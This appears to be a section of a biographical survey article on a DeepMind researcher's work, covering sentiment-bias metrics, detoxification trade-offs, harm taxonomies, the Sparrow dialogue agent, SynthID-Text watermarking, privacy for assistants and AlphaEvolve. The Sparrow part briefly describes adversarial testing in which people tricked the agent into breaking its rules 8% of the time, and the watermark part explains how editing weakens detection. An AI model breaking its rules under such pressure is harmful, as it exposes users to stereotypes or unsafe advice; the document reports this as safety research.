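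To compare two sets of scores, Huang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance:

W = average over all thresholds τ from 0 to 1 of | P(S > τ) − P(S′ > τ) |

S and S′ are the scores for the two prompts, and P(S > τ) is the share of scores above τ. If the two sets are the same size, the distance equals the average difference between their scores when both sets are sorted and paired in order. The sets {0.2, 0.6} and {0.4, 0.8} give pairs that differ by 0.2 each, so the distance is 0.2. Comparing averages would miss some differences. For example, {0.5, 0.5} and {0.1, 0.9} have the same average but a distance of 0.4. The distance for the baker and the accountant was 0.13.

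The individual fairness score is the mean distance between versions of the same prompt. The group fairness score compares the results for each country, occupation or gender with the results for all of them together. Lower scores are better on both measures.

The choice of countries probably makes the bias look larger than it usually is, because Huang and colleagues picked those for which their model generated the most positive or negative text, including Syria, Libya, Denmark and Iceland.

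### Two ways to reduce the bias, and their cost

To reduce the bias, Huang and colleagues continued training their models on passages that mentioned a listed country, occupation or name. For each passage, the computer swapped the word for another from the list and compared the model's internal vectors before and after. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × difference between the two versions

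The penalty, or regulariser, came in two forms. Embedding regularisation penalises any difference in direction between the vectors, which can make the model ignore the word altogether. Sentiment regularisation first passes the vectors through a small sentiment classifier and compares only the results, so the model can still treat a baker and an accountant differently in other ways.

Both methods reduced bias, and a larger λ usually reduced it further, but the text became less relevant to the prompt. The table gives results for occupations, using a 708-million-weight model trained on news. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. A continuation counts as related if its vector is close enough to the prompt's.

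| Model | Perplexity | Related to the prompt | Mentions the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 17.9 | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Embedding, λ = 1 | 17.6 | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| Embedding, λ = 100 | 18.5 | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Sentiment, λ = 10 | 17.6 | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| Sentiment, λ = 1,000 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 2.4% |

Perplexity hardly changed, so measuring it alone would have missed the loss of relevance. With embedding regularisation and λ at 1,000, the model wrote almost the same text about a sheriff and a designer, which is perfectly fair by the fairness measure but useless to a reader. At similar levels of fairness, sentiment regularisation kept the text more relevant.

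Human annotators also found less bias after sentiment regularisation. The distance between their sentiment scores for text about designers and accountants fell from 0.333 to 0.056, and for text about Libya and Iceland it fell from 0.291 to 0.155. They scored only 50 sentences per prompt.

### Is sentiment a good measure?

Sentiment is a narrow proxy for harm. A cheerful sentence can repeat a stereotype, and text about a country at war may be negative for good reason. Huang and colleagues replied that their method works with any measure a classifier can score, and that the definition of fairness might have to come from law or regulators. Neither point shows that equal sentiment is the right goal.

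Because the classifier may also be biased, Huang and his colleagues repeated the measurements with three classifiers: Google's commercial one, one built on the language model BERT, and a simple count of positive and negative words. The word count was less accurate, at 69.6% on a standard test against 92.7% for BERT, but it had no learned associations with countries, jobs or names. Measured bias fell with all three classifiers. The word-count result matters most, because Google's classifier had also labelled the data for sentiment regularisation.

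More recently, *Compared to What?* (2026) criticized attribute-swapping tests for treating every difference as an effect of the changed attribute, although language models also react to harmless rewording. It proposes using paraphrases as a baseline. Huang's ten prompts per attribute reduce the influence of any one wording, but they don't show how much harmless rewording would have changed the scores.

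*COFT* (2026) compares counterfactual versions while a model generates text, rather than during training, and uses the comparison to steer the model's choices. It reports about 20 to 40% less bias than the strongest competing method on two models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

### Making a model less toxic

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues asked whether lower toxicity scores mean better text. Huang is the last of ten authors and one of six who contributed equally. The scores came from Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments to estimate how likely people are to find a text rude or disrespectful enough to leave a discussion. Toxicity is only one kind of harm, and Huang's later team projects on risk taxonomies and the dialogue agent Sparrow covered more kinds.

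Welbl and colleagues compared three interventions on a model with 1.4 billion weights trained on web pages:

- Training filter: remove pages with a toxicity score above a threshold before training. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the pages.
- Output filter: generate up to four continuations, stop at the first that a second classifier rates as almost certainly harmless, and otherwise use the one with the lowest score.
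- Steering: adjust the model's internal vectors during writing so that a small classifier predicts less toxicity, while staying close to the original predictions.

For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations. The table shows how often at least one scored above 0.5.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
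| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Steering | 76% | 25% |
| All three together | 8% | 1% |

### Classifier scores and human ratings

Welbl and colleagues then had people rate 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three ratings each. The average human rating improved along with the classifier's, so the interventions did reduce toxicity.

After strong detoxification, most continuations that the classifier scored above 0.75 were not toxic according to the raters. As truly toxic text gets rarer, the classifier's mistakes make up more of what it flags. Many of these mistakes involved words for identity groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's texts that scored above 0.5, but in 30.2% of such texts after the strictest training filter. Reducing the score further might therefore remove harmless mentions of gay people rather than insults.

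The evidence is most limited for the strongest intervention, which combined all three methods, because it left only three texts in the highest range for people to rate.

### What the filters removed

The model trained with the strictest filter predicted web text about as well as one trained on unfiltered data with less than a third as many weights. On a test of predicting words from a long context, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Raters noticed almost no change in grammar or clarity, so the damage was easy to miss in short samples.

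The damage was also uneven. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it was worse on those about women. The original model had predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group tested, and filtering worsened its predictions of that text the most. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. The classifier gave a score above 0.5 to 27.9% of the African-American English tweets and 15.4% of the white-aligned ones, which helps to explain the difference.

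When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the classifier still scored text generated from African-American English tweets as more toxic, even with the strictest training filter. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects, but they rated only 100 samples per setting.

Prediction loss can also understate such bias. If an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per word piece on a text of n pieces can rise by no more than

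−ln(ε) / n

A filter that blocked texts about women three times out of four would raise the loss on a 100-piece text by at most 0.014, so a small increase in loss is weak evidence that a filter is fair.

A few months earlier, another team's paper, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), had reported similar harm. It found that detoxified models became worse at continuing African-American English and avoided mentioning minority identities. Welbl and colleagues extended this finding to more groups and kinds of data, and thought that less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off.

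They also warned against assuming a technique would work equally well elsewhere, and later results partly support this. In *UniDetox* (2025), the results of several established methods varied a lot between models, and a written safety instruction made the output much less diverse. The paper's own method transferred better, and its training text, produced with GPT-2 XL, reduced toxicity in three other models of about 7 billion weights without separate tuning.

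## DeepMind team projects on harms, watermarking and algorithm discovery

Huang's later DeepMind papers have long author lists, which don't show what each person did. The paper on Sparrow, a dialogue agent, has 34 names. But the Sparrow and AlphaEvolve papers also include statements of who did what, and Huang's name appears several times in both. dblp also lists him as one of many co-authors on the papers about Gopher, a large language model from 2021, and AlphaCode, a 2022 system that writes programs for coding competitions.

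### Classifying the harms of language models

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) is a shorter version. Huang was one of 23 authors of each paper. The table uses the 2022 names for the areas.

| Risk area | How the harm arises | Example |
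|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | The model repeats unjust or abusive language from its training data | Defining a family as a married man and woman with children |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or correctly infers private or dangerous information | Leaking personal data |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives a high probability to false or misleading text | Bad medical or legal advice |
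| Malicious uses | People use the model to cause harm on purpose | Personalised scams, code for cyberattacks |
| Human-computer interaction harms | People misjudge a system that talks like a person | Relying on it where it is unsafe |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Wide use consumes energy and spreads the benefits unevenly | Worse jobs, less income for artists |

The team collected the risks in workshops at DeepMind and then searched the literature for gaps. They separated risks that researchers had already observed in language models from those they only anticipated. Job losses were still an anticipated risk in 2022. Weidinger and her co-authors thought widespread unemployment fairly unlikely in the short to medium term, and worried more that the new jobs would mostly be low-paid ones such as content moderation. They did not weigh the risks against the benefits of language models,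 and they left out superintelligence and anything that depended on capabilities several years away.

Naming a harm is easier than measuring it. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, listed six things that the designers of a harm benchmark should specify:

- what the harm is, and what falls outside the definition;
- whether it is an unfair portrayal of people, an unfair share of resources such as jobs or loans, or worse performance for some groups;
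- whether one output is enough to cause harm, as with a slur, or the harm appears only across many outputs, as when a model nearly always makes doctors male;
- the context, meaning the surrounding text, the application and the society in which people use it;
- who suffers the harm: the people the text is about, its readers, its apparent author or society at large;
- which demographic groups the benchmark compares, and why.

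Rauh, Huang and their colleagues then checked 17 existing benchmarks against the list. None directly measured whether resources were shared unfairly, only four covered harm from single outputs, and all were in English. One of the 17 was the sentiment test that Huang had helped to design in 2019. The team noted that writers rarely mention a majority trait, so a test of this kind that compares "gay marriage" with "straight marriage" partly measures how unusual the second phrase is.

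They also examined Perspective API, the toxicity classifier from the detoxification study. It predicts how a reader will react, but many language model benchmarks use it to measure harm to the people a text is about. It can also miss context that makes a text harmless, such as when a researcher writes that some faulty experiments "should all be killed."

### Sparrow: training a dialogue agent with rules

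Sparrow was an attempt to reduce some of these harms. To build it, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022) trained Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, to answer questions with help from Google Search. Huang was one of six people who designed and built the reinforcement learning and one of five who designed and built the bias analyses. He was also part of a larger group that ran exploratory experiments.

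The team wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", instead of asking people whether an answer was "harmful". In one task, raters picked the best of several replies. In another, a participant received a single rule, tried to trick the agent into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. The team used these judgements to train two kinds of reward model, one to predict how much people would like a reply and the other to estimate the probability that a dialogue breaks a given rule. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward combined the preference score with the average score over all the rules.

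The reward models also help to choose each reply. Sparrow drafts eight, four of them based on search results, and the computer picks the one with the highest value of

R = e^p / (e^p + e^a) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the preference score of the reply, a is the average preference score on a set of test replies, and each r is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. A single violation lowers the score fairly little. With 23 rules, a reply that almost certainly breaks one (r = 0.01) and follows all the others loses only 18% of its score, so it can still score highest if people like it better.

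When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a prompted version of Chinchilla that always searched. A supported answer can still be false, because the source may be wrong. In a separate check of 100 ordinary conversations, some of the researchers rated around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

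The 8% is an average, and Sparrow did no better than the baselines on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being, and the agent could often find a web page to support medical advice or even a stereotype.

Splitting harm into rules made the judgements more consistent. Agreement between raters was 0.53 when they judged specific rules and 0.37 when they judged harm in general, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But specific rules miss harms that the rule writers did not anticipate. Of the 566 dialogues in which participants looked for any kind of harm, at least 19 contained one that no rule covered.

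The bias analyses, which Huang helped design, found that reinforcement learning increased the model's bias. On a test about gender and occupations, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no preference for stereotypes and 1 means always choosing them. On questions with too little information to answer, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, apparently in large part because the trained model answered "I don't know" less often. Rules about single replies don't prevent this kind of bias because each answer might look harmless to a rater who sees only one.

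### SynthID-Text: watermarking by tournament

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text that software can recognise. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark. Huang is fourth of the 24 authors.

A company can identify AI text in other ways. It can store everything its model writes and search for matches, but this raises privacy concerns. It can also train a classifier to tell human and machine writing apart, but such classifiers do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may mislabel non-native speakers' writing as AI-generated more often. A watermark avoids both problems if the company running the model adds it as the model writes.

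A language model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word piece), and the computer normally draws one at random. SynthID-Text changes only how the word is drawn. The computer combines a secret key with the last four words to produce a seed, a number that starts a repeatable sequence of random-looking numbers. It uses the seed to give every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. It then draws two candidates using the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie.

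For example, a model that has written "The soup was" might give "hot" a probability of 70% and "cold" 30%. The two candidates are both "hot" 49% of the time, both "cold" 9% of the time, and one of each 42% of the time. The scores can affect the result only when the candidates differ.

| Score of "hot" | Score of "cold" | Chance of writing "hot" | Chance of writing "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | 30% |
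| 1 | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 0 | 91% | 9% |
| 0 | 1 | 49% | 51% |

The four rows are equally likely, and the chance of "hot" averages 70% over them, the same probability the model gave it. Dathathri and colleagues call this property non-distortion. However, the chosen word has an average score of 0.605, compared with 0.5 for a word written without the key.

The full method adds more rounds, each with a new set of scores. With three rounds, eight candidates compete in pairs until one is left. The team generally used 30 rounds, which would require drawing more than a billion candidates, but the computer can calculate the changed probabilities directly, as in the table.

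To check a text, the detector uses the key to work out the scores again and averages them:

score = (1 / mT) Σ g(word, round)

where T is the number of words, m is the number of rounds, and g is the 0 or 1 that a word received in a round. The sum runs over all words and all rounds. A score well above 0.5 suggests that the text carries the watermark. The detector doesn't need the language model, so the check is cheap.

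The example also shows why the watermark is hard to detect in short texts. With one round, the average score of unmarked text typically varies by about 0.1 either way over 25 words, which is as large as the watermark's effect. Over 400 words the variation falls to 0.025, so a score of 0.605 stands out. Extra rounds help, but each adds less than the one before. Predictable text is also difficult, because when the model is certain of the next word, both candidates are the same and the scores can't affect the choice. A famous quotation or a standard answer therefore carries almost no watermark. Heavy editing weakens the watermark too, because replacing one word also changes the seeds for the next four.

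Dathathri and colleagues collected user feedback on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found that the watermark did not make the responses worse. This feedback is strong evidence about quality, but it does not measure how well the detector works. In separate tests on several models, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the best comparable watermarks. Google put it into Gemini and Gemini Advanced. SynthID-Text cannot identify text from a model whose owner doesn't use it, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that no method of detecting AI text is foolproof.

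### Privacy for AI assistants

*Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024), for which dblp lists Huang second to last of 13 authors, is about assistants that fill in forms for people. Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy in which information should flow only as the setting where someone shared it permits. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what terms people share it. An assistant with access to someone's email might know both their allergies and their salary. It should put the allergies on a clinic's form and the salary on a mortgage application, even if both forms have a box for "other information". A simple list of secrets would not be enough, because each fact is appropriate on one form and not on the other.

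### AlphaEvolve

Huang is one of nine authors, out of 18, credited with equal contributions on the 2025 AlphaEvolve paper. Novikov and colleagues write that he and Ngân Vũ oversaw the practical applications. The two also worked on speeding up Gemini's training, and Huang contributed to a chip design, the final version of the system and its infrastructure. He was one of five people who did most of the code reviews.

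A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats this loop:

1. It takes an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model proposes a change, usually as pieces of code to find and replace.
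4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it, starting with easy tests so that bad programs drop out early.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, where good programs are more likely to serve as starting points later.

The database also keeps a variety of programs, because the best one so far may not lead to further improvements. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one to generate many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions. In tests on matrix multiplication, results were clearly worse when the team used only a small model or kept giving the model the same starting program.

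One early result was a formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve's formula gives each machine the score

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would use and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ. A job that would use 20% of both on one machine scores −2.4 there. On a machine where it would use 10% of the processing power and 40% of the memory, it scores −4.75, so the first machine gets the job. After Google introduced the formula everywhere, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Engineers could also read and check it, which was one reason for choosing it over a neural network.

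Huang worked more directly on Gemini's training. Chips multiply large matrices in smaller tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the size, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half to test the result. The operation ran 23% faster on average with this rule than with the rule experts had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Yanislav Donchev led this application. AlphaEvolve had a smaller success in chip design, where it removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit, but Google's other design tools found the same saving independently.

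AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. For 56 years, nobody had improved on that with a method that also works for complex numbers and can be repeated on larger matrices. The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, mostly about finding the best example of some mathematical object. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

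All of this depends on the evaluator. A computer can count multiplications or time a program, but it can't run most laboratory experiments, and Novikov and colleagues call this the system's main limitation. Evaluation was also a problem in Huang's work on toxicity, where the automatic score was unreliable.

In its progress report of May 2026, the AlphaEvolve team describes uses beyond Google's own computers. AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. For electricity grids, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Kohli and Vahdat specify in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* that this gain came from simulations. AlphaEvolve also designed circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones for Google's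 Willow quantum processor. The report credits Huang as one of 18 people who developed the system, while other collaborators led the individual applications.

### Views on AI risk and policy

Huang's known positions on AI risk all appear in papers he wrote with others. In one of them, Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2022 that organisations that develop language models bear much of the responsibility for preventing harm. These organisations often build the applications as well, and few outsiders had enough access to test the models. Weidinger and colleagues also asked who should decide when a model is "safe enough", and suggested that some high-stakes uses may have to wait because nobody can give strong enough assurances.

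Glaese and colleagues noted that their method for making Sparrow follow rules could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones, so they wanted the people affected to know the rules and help control them. They wrote the first set themselves, with advice from legal and other experts, and called for wider participation in future.
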